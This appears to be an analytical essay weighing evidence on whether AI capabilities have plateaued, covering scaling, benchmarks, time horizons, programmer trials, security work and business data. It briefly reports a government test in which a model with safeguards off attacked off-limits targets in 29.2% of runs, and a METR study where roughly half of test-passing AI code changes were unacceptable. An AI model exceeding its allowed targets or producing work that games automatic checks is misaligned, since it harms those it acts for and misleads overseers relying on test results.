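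If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, as in the study that Marcus checked in 2024, a model that needs ten times today's budget could be trained on today's budget in a little over two years. The same computing power would become 2.8 times as effective each year, which under the 2020 formula would lower loss by about 5% a year, even with no growth in spending. The costs in the table above don't reflect these gains because they were calculated on the assumption that nobody finds a better method.

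Before 2026, OpenAI's loss actually fell by less than half that much a year. Perhaps the company used the savings to make its models cheaper to run instead of better. Making existing abilities cheaper raises the best performance only if someone spends the savings on a more capable model.

Forecasters also point out that better models followed every claim that AI had hit a wall. GPT-4 appeared a year after Marcus's essay of March 2022. OpenAI announced o3 within weeks of the reports about Orion, and Claude Opus 4.5 doubled GPT-5's time horizon within four months of GPT-5's poor reception. This record should make people cautious about the next such claim. But several skeptics were talking only about pretraining, and for about three years they had a good case.

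Marcus also cites executives who now want something new. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* cites a talk in which Altman, the head of OpenAI, bets that there is a new architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced. Marcus calls this a retreat from Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Altman's quoted words are weaker than "concedes" suggests, since someone can hope for a better architecture while still getting gains from the present one.

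### Whether a gain from tools is a gain of the model

Marcus has a more principled answer to all these replies. He was arguing against the idea that more data and more chips would be enough to reach AGI, and in his Fortune article he concluded that "pure scaling has not worked". Reasoning training, tools and harnesses add to pure scaling, so their success supports his view that LLMs needed something else. By the same logic, when a system improves because of its tools or its harness, the LLM itself has not improved.

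This depends partly on what counts as part of the model. If a model does a sum by writing and running a short program, the computer does the arithmetic, but the model has to identify that a program would help and write it correctly. Any reasonable definition would include the effects of post-training, because post-training changes the numbers inside the network. A reasoning model's gains are therefore gains of an LLM, even though they did not come from a larger pretraining run.

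Researchers can also separate the two by changing one and holding the other fixed. ARC-AGI-3 did this with its Standard harness, and the best score on it still reached 62.7% within six months of the test's release. OpenAI's work on mathematics provides a rougher comparison. The Free Press Journal reports that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that they began producing important results after it switched to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76. If the rest of the system stayed much the same, the new base model explains the improvement. However, the account is OpenAI's own, and the company may have changed other things too.

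Pachocki describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. This is close to the view of some skeptics, such as Ruthenis, who claims that GPT-3.5 was already capable of what came later. The two disagree about whether pretraining has added anything since GPT-3.5. The new mathematical results, and the fall in loss that preceded them, support Pachocki's position that it has.

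The distinction between model and harness matters for the claim that larger LLMs alone will become AGI, and Marcus has a strong case against that claim. The distinction doesn't support the claim that AI capabilities have been flat, because that claim is about what the systems can do. A company that loses customers to a competitor's AI system, or a bank whose software is broken into by an AI system, is in the same position whether the network or the harness has improved.

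Better base models don't automatically make better products. Mowshowitz thought that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the latest models in OpenAI's loss figures, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. In *AI #197*, he says he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. He is only one user, but his experience illustrates how the harness and post-training can undo a gain from pretraining as well as add to it.

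### Abilities that LLMs are said to lack

The other theoretical argument is that general intelligence requires certain abilities, LLMs have made no progress on any of them, and gains elsewhere therefore don't count. This argument doesn't depend on training costs. The clearest version is the list of six unsolved research problems mentioned at the start, which range from hierarchical planning to reliability.

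Much of the evidence for that list comes from systems that are not LLMs. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, learned from 971,000 human games and then practiced against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. MuZero learned 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th without more training. These examples show that earlier AI systems had the problems on the list, but not whether LLMs have made progress on them.

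Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more careful claim in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He used "plateau-ist" for people who, like him, think that LLMs will stop improving before they can transform the world. Some plateau-ists, he wrote, think that LLMs have the wrong design, and others expect the world to run out of data or computing power first. He did not explain his own reasons because he feared that a correct account of what LLMs lack would help people build dangerous AI sooner. Withholding them may be responsible, but it means readers cannot check his reasoning.

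In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau", which he called "a poor choice born of sloppy thinking". He compared LLMs to chess engines. Each new version of the engine Stockfish easily beats the last, so chess engines show no sign of a plateau, but they will never take over the world. He wrote that he should have said LLMs may keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at other, essential things.

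An example in his note explains much of the dispute. If a test is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine's score will stop at 50% however good its chess becomes. We could call that a plateau, but only on that test. If a job requires both skills at once, the engine will fail every time. The missing-abilities argument is therefore compatible with every trend line in the forecasters' graphs. It is a prediction about AGI, and accepting it gives no reason to say that AI capabilities have been flat.

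### Measuring the missing abilities

Whether LLMs have made no progress on these problems is a separate question, and the answer varies from one problem to another.

**Reliability** is the easiest of the missing abilities to measure, and the claim that it has not improved is wrong. The length of task that the best model completes 80% of the time rose from 37 seconds for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl also thought that reasoning models were more reliable than earlier ones, but they stress that an existing ability may still be too unreliable to use, as a food delivery app would be if it worked only 80% of the time.

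A skeptic may reply that some jobs require success 99.999% of the time. That would be a fair standard for some uses, but it is hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a tester would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Long before he doubted scaling, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that he did not expect LLMs to disappoint economically, but that if they did, the reason would be poor reliability.

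Data efficiency has two meanings, and the evidence differs for each. LLMs have become far better at learning from a few examples within a single task, as the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores shows. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need less text than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

But in total, LLMs still learn from far more text than people do. At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, which is close to AlphaStar's 60,000 years. Developers want to reduce the amount of text they need because they are short of it. According to the Living Library's commentary on the AI Index, AI-written text has not yet proved a full substitute in pretraining. Skeptics are right that LLMs are far less efficient than people in this sense, but that is a weaker claim than saying there has been no progress.

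**Generalization**, the ability to handle things that a model's training data does not cover well, is harder to test because outsiders can't see what that data contains. The 2020 scaling study measured a mild form of it. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on one collection of web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. Larger models predicted this unfamiliar text better, but the gap between their performance on familiar and unfamiliar text stayed roughly constant. Forecasters could cite the improvement, and skeptics the constant gap. It is unclear whether the result holds for the large models of 2026, or for material as unfamiliar as a new branch of mathematics.

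More recent results show how uneven the abilities are. The United Nations University (UNU) reports in its summary of the AI Index that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got only 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. It is hard to imagine a person with that combination of abilities, which supports skeptics who say that skill in one area doesn't spread to others as it does in people. But the clock score is from a single date, so it doesn't show whether models are improving at the task. UNU gives scores from two dates for a test of ordinary computer tasks, and success on that test rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%.

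**Planning and video** fall somewhere in between. Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into smaller tasks that have parts of their own. For example, making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Software projects that take a person a working week need some of this planning, and models can reportedly now complete them. But Cotra points out that some long tasks are really bundles of short ones, which is a reason not to give the models full credit. UNU reports that robots still fail at nearly 9 out of 10 household tasks, so planning in the physical world remains very poor. That figure is weak evidence of whether LLMs have learned anything from video, since a robot can fail because of its hands.

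The skeptics' strongest argument is that LLMs lack **continual learning**. Once a company releases an LLM, the numbers inside the network normally stay fixed until the company trains it again. The model can use what it reads during a conversation, and results on ARC-AGI-3 show that models have become much better at learning the rules of a new game while playing it. But the network is the same after the session as it was before, whereas a person would remember the game the next day.

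A harness can save notes for the model to read later, which again raises the question of what counts as the model. One way to test the whole system would be to give it the same job for six months without retraining, and compare its mistakes in the first and last months with those of a new employee. If it improved as much as the employee did, a skeptic could still correctly say that the LLM itself had learned nothing, because all the learning was in the notes, but that would no longer be a reason to expect the system to fail at the job.

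## Evidence from use: users' reports, trials and business data

Some people have in effect run a simpler version of that test by giving successive models the same job. In June 2024, four friends founded a company that would use LLMs to search large codebases for security flaws. They hoped to take over much of the work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to find such flaws before criminals do. In the spring of 2025, one of the founders described how each new model had performed.

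He considered the job a good test of general ability because no public benchmark resembled it. Existing security tests gave a model an isolated piece of code, or a small web application with a description of the challenge. His company's scanner had to navigate a real project too large for a model to read at once, work out what the project was meant to protect, and analyze the code well enough to find where the protection failed.

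Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out within the company's first three months. When the founders used it in place of GPT-4o in parts of the scanner, scores on their internal tests quickly approached the maximum. The scanner also made fewer basic mistakes and judged the severity of flaws better. They then tried nearly every major release whose developer claimed an improvement. The October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users call Claude 3.6, brought a small gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a smaller one. No other model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference.

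The scanner kept getting better, but only through ordinary engineering. The founder hesitated to publish this in case it reflected badly on his team. Then founders of AI start-ups in other industries told him that they had also seen good benchmark scores followed by mediocre results in their own products. He concluded that the models had hardly improved since August 2024 at taking on new tasks or a larger share of people's work.

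His complaint covers about seven months, starting just after a release that he found much better than GPT-4o, so it doesn't support the claim that nothing has improved since GPT-3.5.

### Cheating, bad tests or bad training

The founder considered three explanations for the gap between test scores and usefulness. One was that AI companies cheat by training on test questions, which he guessed explained part of the gap. The companies had strong motives to cheat, most of the tests they cited were public, and he knew of nobody who had faced legal consequences for it.

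A reader replied with results from Kagi, a small search company that runs its own tests. Kagi says it keeps the questions offline, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained on them. GPT-4.5 got 69% right and GPT-4o got 48%. But Kagi's results for the models the founder used most are closer to his experience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and Claude 3.6 scored 44%. The percentages suggest a test of about 62 questions, so the newer model got only about six more right, which could be chance.

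A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company works hard to keep test questions out of its training data. The employee admitted that the company also tries to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks and had probably fitted its models too closely to some of them.

That admission fits the founder's next explanation, that benchmarks no longer track usefulness. He compared them to IQ tests, whose scores help predict how a person will do at work partly because people don't train for the puzzles. Developers do train models for benchmarks, so the scores may not predict how useful a model will be. He also noted that almost all benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems, while an employee has to remember what they learned half an hour ago.

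Another reader thought METR's time horizons already explained his experience, because his tasks would take a professional much longer than an hour. We can check this with METR's formula, again assuming the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. Suppose an expert needs 16 hours to find a serious flaw in a large project.

| Model | Time horizon | Expected success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|
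| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 1% |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | 69% |

The horizon grew eightfold from GPT-4o to o1, but the success rate on 16-hour tasks would have risen by only 5 percentage points, and someone with such tasks might not have noticed. A further eighteenfold increase, to Opus 4.6, would have added 38 points. An exponential trend can therefore feel flat to users whose tasks are far beyond the current horizon, and later feel like a sudden breakthrough.

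The founder's remaining explanation was that the models were capable enough but their training held them back. Security engineers at large companies already have more warnings than they can handle, so they want to hear only about flaws an attacker could exploit. The models kept reporting "potential" problems even after he had explained this. He suspected that chatbot training rewards models for sounding smart, and that pointing out a possible fault sounds smarter than saying the code is fine. This is a small nuisance in conversation but a serious problem in a product that combines many model answers. A reader with a start-up in another industry had a similar problem: the company's customer-service model failed to indicate when it lacked information.

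Some readers had found ways around this, such as asking the model to list every fault and then decide which were worth mentioning. If simple instructions like these worked on the founder's scanner, the models had the ability and he hadn't worked out how to use it.

### Objections to the founder's measurements

The more serious objections were about how the company measured progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored near the maximum on the company's internal tests, so a reader asked whether later models had no room to score higher. This can't be the whole explanation, because the founder also saw no change in his developers' ability to find new flaws, which has no maximum score.

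The same reader said the company may have built its scanner around one model's behavior, which would put any replacement at a disadvantage. Another reader said OpenAI's o1 worked poorly on long tasks without a specially designed harness. A second person who used LLMs for penetration testing had also seen gains from Anthropic's models and none from OpenAI's reasoning models, but was unsure whether the models or the prompts were the cause.

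The founder accepted some of the criticism and edited the post, because his original wording had exaggerated the difficulties. He said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was now the company's main model. He hadn't tried GPT-4.5 because it was too expensive to use in the product. His finding covers models his company could afford, which matters to a business, but it doesn't show whether the best model has improved.

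Other people had the opposite experience to his over the same months. A reader at a consulting firm said that in about six months, LLMs had gone from a free extra that needed an hour's training to a tool that could automate about half of the firm's work for $50 per person a month. When asked, the reader said that "automate" mostly meant doing the work faster, not handing it over entirely. Someone else cited Terence Tao, who had compared working with GPT-4 to advising an incompetent graduate student, and with an early o1 to advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent one. An OpenAI employee who worked on testing suggested that "narrow" described recent progress more fairly than the founder's harsher description. The employee thought the gains in mathematics and small programming tasks were overwhelming, but that the public evidence for broader gains was weaker.

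### What happened to security work

In March 2026 a reader asked the founder whether he still felt the same way. Someone, apparently the founder, replied that things were completely different and that the flaws his company was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models were astonishing. Another reader reported that several friends who audit cryptocurrency software had noticed a sudden rise in major discoveries over the previous few weeks and attributed it to AI.

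Published reports describe a similar change. *A flood of useful security reports* (Alden, 2026) recounts that Google researchers found in 2024 that LLMs could identify real problems, but only with a lot of guidance and on small test cases. By February 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in important software, including the Linux kernel, with far less help. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company AISLE, which says its AI system discovered all twelve flaws announced in January 2026 in OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the internet's traffic. This is AISLE's own account, and its engineering may deserve as much credit as the model.

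In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Claude Mythos at finding security flaws (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*). Unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was available to anyone. In September the institute tested how often models carried out a simulated attack on off-limits targets. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase could mean that the newer model is more capable, more willing to break rules, or both.

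Some of the evidence is less impressive. Schneier also links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as Mythos when it had more guidance. Mythos found only one minor flaw in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. The number of reported flaws is an even rougher measure of AI capability. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft's monthly security update fixed a record 206 flaws in June 2026 and 622 in July, and links the trend to AI. But the models can't have become three times as good in a month, so much of the jump must come from how many people were searching and when Microsoft released its fixes.

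The founder's original observation may well have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to the following year. His field, security, may also be unusually easy for AI. The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that finding flaws might suit LLMs better than any other problem in software, because it depends on known patterns and offers a clear signal of success. The founder had chosen security to test whether progress was spreading beyond narrow programming tasks. If Ptacek is right, the later success in security is weak evidence that it has.

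### Why users' judgments drift

In August 2025, Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models, although the newer ones did better on benchmarks. Wilkins repeated the remark in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, an article at the news site Futurism, and added that "the tech really isn't getting better". Marcus had claimed much less. He described only what he had heard, left room for a modest gain, and spoke only months after companies had begun using the 2025 models.

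Users are well placed to judge whether a model helps them with a particular job today. Their comparisons across several years are less reliable, because the jobs they give to models change as the models improve. For example, a programmer who always gave a model the longest tasks it had an even chance of completing would give GPT-4 4-minute tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 12-hour tasks. Both would fail half the time, so she would see no progress if she judged them by how often they failed.

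Users' standards change too. The consultant compared the LLMs of two years earlier to high-school interns and those of 2025 to graduate-student interns. People expect more of a graduate student, so users may be just as dissatisfied as before.

Asking the same people about different dates at the same time can reduce this drift. METR (2026) did this in a survey of people who use AI tools at work. Respondents typically estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. These estimates contradict the claim that usefulness has been flat, but they rely on people's memories and on their guesses about how much they would have done without AI. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew from its earlier research how badly people can misjudge such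 effects.

### METR's trials with programmers

That research, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial of 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks that took about 2 hours each and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had defined the tasks in advance, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting up the work or writing longer code.

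The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the reduction at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had received a description of the trial, had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

This is strong evidence that users can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them, but weaker evidence about AI in general. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them very well, so AI had less to add. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The study warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would have the same effect.

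Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) had found the opposite in trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among 4,867 programmers, those with an AI tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, give or take about 20 percentage points. Less experienced programmers gained more. The tool was of an older kind than the ones in METR's trial, but this doesn't show that AI became less useful in between, because the two studies used different people, projects and measures of output.

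A fair test of progress would repeat the trial with newer models. METR started such a test in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time per task when using AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
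| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

For the returning programmers, the estimate went from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup. But METR considers the new figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

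Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and that AI cuts five of them to 1 hour but doesn't help with the others. With AI, all ten take 55 hours instead of 100, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no saving.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to give up AI. Some programmers now worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more confidently that recent models speed programmers up.

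People's reluctance to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, is some evidence that they value it, apparently more than they did in early 2025. But the programmers in the original trial thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't, so this reluctance doesn't prove that people get more done with AI.

### Code that passes the tests

METR's other study of usefulness helps explain why good benchmark scores and a slowdown could occur together. METR (2026) looked for solutions that pass the tests although nobody would want to use them, the opposite of the problem in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found tests that rejected correct solutions. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The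 maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. The reviewers also saw 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The estimate of roughly half already accounts for this inconsistency.

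The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after criticism. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also didn't require the models to write tests for their changes, which made the comparison more lenient.

The acceptance rate was low, but it rose over time. On average, the models gained about 10 percentage points a year less by the reviewers' standard than on the automatic tests. METR regards that difference as only suggestive, and it became much smaller and statistically insignificant when METR included only models that were the best when released. The study supports skeptics who say that benchmark scores overstate usefulness, but not those who say that usefulness has stopped rising.

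### More code, and somewhat more software

Studies of companies follow many more people than these trials, though researchers can't assign AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The study covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

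The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though they think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

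The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but slower damage to the code might not show up in that figure. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per programmer a month between July 2025 and April 2026.

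The gain was also concentrated in newer projects. Using AI raised output by 44% in those created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the result of METR's original trial, which took place in large, mature projects.

Programmers produced more the longer they used AI, but the models were improving during the same months, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better models. Researchers tried to separate the two by looking for jumps after major releases. They found some, but as a check they also tested a fictional release dated to August 2025 and found a jump just as large. A skeptic could therefore argue that the gain came from programmers getting better at using AI.

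*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence that the tools themselves improved. It covers more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, from 2022 to 2026, and compares each programmer who took up an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as someone types raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The effects also followed the timing of major model launches. Newer tools have better harnesses as well as better models, so this is evidence about the whole system.

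But the increase was much smaller for finished software.

| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other work and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that extra AI output is useless without extra human work. To see what 0.25 implies, consider a single stage at which AI output A and human effort H start at 1 and matter equally. The stage then produces

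Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A doubles while H stays the same, Y rises by 21%, and even an infinite A would raise Y by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a model could become vastly better at writing code and hardly change the output of a team whose reviewers work no faster. Its effect would be much larger if it could also take over the reviewing.

Even the extra releases may not have reached many users. In four large app stores, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data can't show which, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use. According to MIT Sloan, one of its economists has heard that programmers can now do a day's work in minutes. That may be true of writing code, but a 30% increase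 in releases is a much smaller gain.

### Adoption, profits and delay

Data on whole businesses look even flatter. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

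This supports skeptics who doubt that AI has become more valuable to business, but only in part. The figure shows that AI's effect on profits hasn't spread to more companies, but not whether the effect has grown at the companies that already had one. A company that gained 1% in profit from AI one year and 5% the next would count as a yes both times. The figure also depends on managers' judgments of what caused their profits.

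AI adoption is rising, but not explosively. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question both times, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. Adoption doesn't measure ability, since firms may adopt a tool because it has improved or become cheaper, or because their competitors use it.

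Economic effects can lag behind ability because a company has to buy the tools, staff have to learn to use them, and managers have to reorganize the work around them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated effect on a programmer's output grew from about 1.5 times after three months of AI use to 2 times after nine. That company placed no limit on spending and was keen on AI, so most others will probably take longer. He and colleagues note that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where companies changed how they worked. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that this investment was not showing up in the productivity statistics.

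Companies take time to find uses for new models, so flat profits are weak evidence that AI has stopped improving. Profits could be flat because the models have stalled, or because the models are improving quickly and companies haven't caught up. Rising profits would be weak evidence for the forecasters for the same reason. If AI companies stopped training new models tomorrow, other businesses could keep finding uses for the existing ones for years, and their profits could rise without any improvement in the models.

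But forecasters can't cite the delay indefinitely. To make their claim testable, they would have to say in advance how long the delay should last for a particular kind of business. Software companies would be a good first test because they adopted AI early and keep detailed records. If they have used the models of 2026 for two or three years and still release little more software that people use than before, it will be hard to blame slow adoption.

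## Measurements of AI on actual research work

AI companies should benefit from new models sooner than other businesses, because they get each model first, their staff know how to use it, and the work they most want help with is building the next one. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how well their models do this work, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. OpenAI's and Google's figures seem to count against the forecasters, and METR's findings against the skeptics, but the two sets of results may be compatible.

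### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

On November 21, 2026, Naam compared time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with the length of task that models complete when OpenAI and Google use them for their own work. Both figures are for an 80% success rate. He took OpenAI's figure from a post on research acceleration, and Google's from the model card (a public description of a model's abilities and risks) for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on September 30.

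| Benchmark-based horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI-based estimate, matched to the company's model | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI-based estimate for the best model on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the first row uses the same internal figures, the benchmark estimates for the companies' own models were between 6 and 7 hours.

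Naam calls AI's abilities impressive and doesn't say that AI has stopped improving. He grants that the forecasters he criticizes have often been "stunningly accurate", but he argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do in ordinary, messy work because they favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. The commentator Hanania used one of Naam's charts to make this point in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, answering a critic who had cited METR's horizons and the ECI as evidence of exponential growth.

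Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict, a claim that matters more for the dispute over flat progress. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 2.2-fold in four months. If OpenAI's grew by only 20% in that time, the annual rate would still be 73%, which is below the forecasts but not flat. Four months is also a short period for measuring growth, particularly when both endpoints are estimates.

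OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. This can be consistent with a 12-minute horizon because the definition allows for human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of 4 to 8 hours had needed human intervention. An agent that often needs such help can do a large part of a day's work and still have a short 80% horizon.

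The choice of success rate also affects the measured horizon. The headline of the Russian report on OpenAI's research, mentioned earlier, says the agents complete 46% of short research tasks on their own. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, has to be much shorter than those tasks.

### Turning index points into hours

METR did not measure the horizons on the benchmark side of Naam's comparison. From May until its update in November, it had no reliable way to measure a horizon above 16 hours, so anyone who wanted a figure for a newer model had to infer one. The natural method is to take models with both an ECI score and a horizon, fit a line to the ECI score and the logarithm of the horizon, and extend it. If C is a model's ECI score and k is the number of points per doubling, then

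h = h₀ · 2^((C − C₀)/k),

where C₀ and h₀ are the score and the horizon of a model that METR has measured.

The result depends heavily on k. GPT-5 has an ECI score of 150 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra has an ECI score of 167. The table shows what Astra's 80% horizon would be for different values of k.

| Points per doubling (k) | Doublings since GPT-5 | Estimated 80% horizon | Ratio to 12 minutes |
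|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 21 hours | 106 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 8 hours | 40 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.4 hours | 22 |

For OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to Astra, each doubling of the 50% horizon corresponded to a score 4 to 5 points higher. Going from GPT-5's 25 minutes to 26.7 hours takes six doublings, which at that rate would require a score of 174 to 180. No public model scored that high on September 1, and Astra, released two days later, scored 167. The 26.7-hour estimate therefore requires either a steeper line than these models' results suggest or a different assumption about how 80% horizons relate to 50% horizons.

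METR's November update offers a check on these ratios. If Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, as reported, and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the 80% horizon is about 8 hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This is much closer to Naam's ratio of 33 for matched models than to 133, so 33 is probably the better ratio to cite, though it is still a very large gap.

### Objections to the comparison

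Naam lists three objections to his argument, the first being that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This somewhat weakens his estimate for the best model, but the gap remains large with METR's reported figure in place of the ECI-based one.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177 if an Anthropic model set the benchmark figure, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published any as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic may therefore have a large lead on real work, but outsiders can't confirm it.

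The third objection, that some of the tasks were impossible, is more serious than it may sound. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to analyze data that doesn't contain the answer. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks, but real research is full of them. If a share q of tasks is impossible at every length, METR's formula becomes

p = (1 − q) · σ(β · (log h − log t)).

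Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours when every task is possible. Adding impossible tasks changes both horizons by very different amounts.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | 31 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 15% | 26 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 19% | 23 hours | 15 minutes |

With 19% of tasks impossible, the model's 80% horizon is about as short as OpenAI's internal one, although its ability is the same in every row. At 20% or more, it has no 80% horizon, because it would fail more than a fifth of even the shortest tasks people gave it. The calculation shows that an 80% horizon is a fragile measure for real work and that a 50% horizon would be much more informative. It does not show that 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible.

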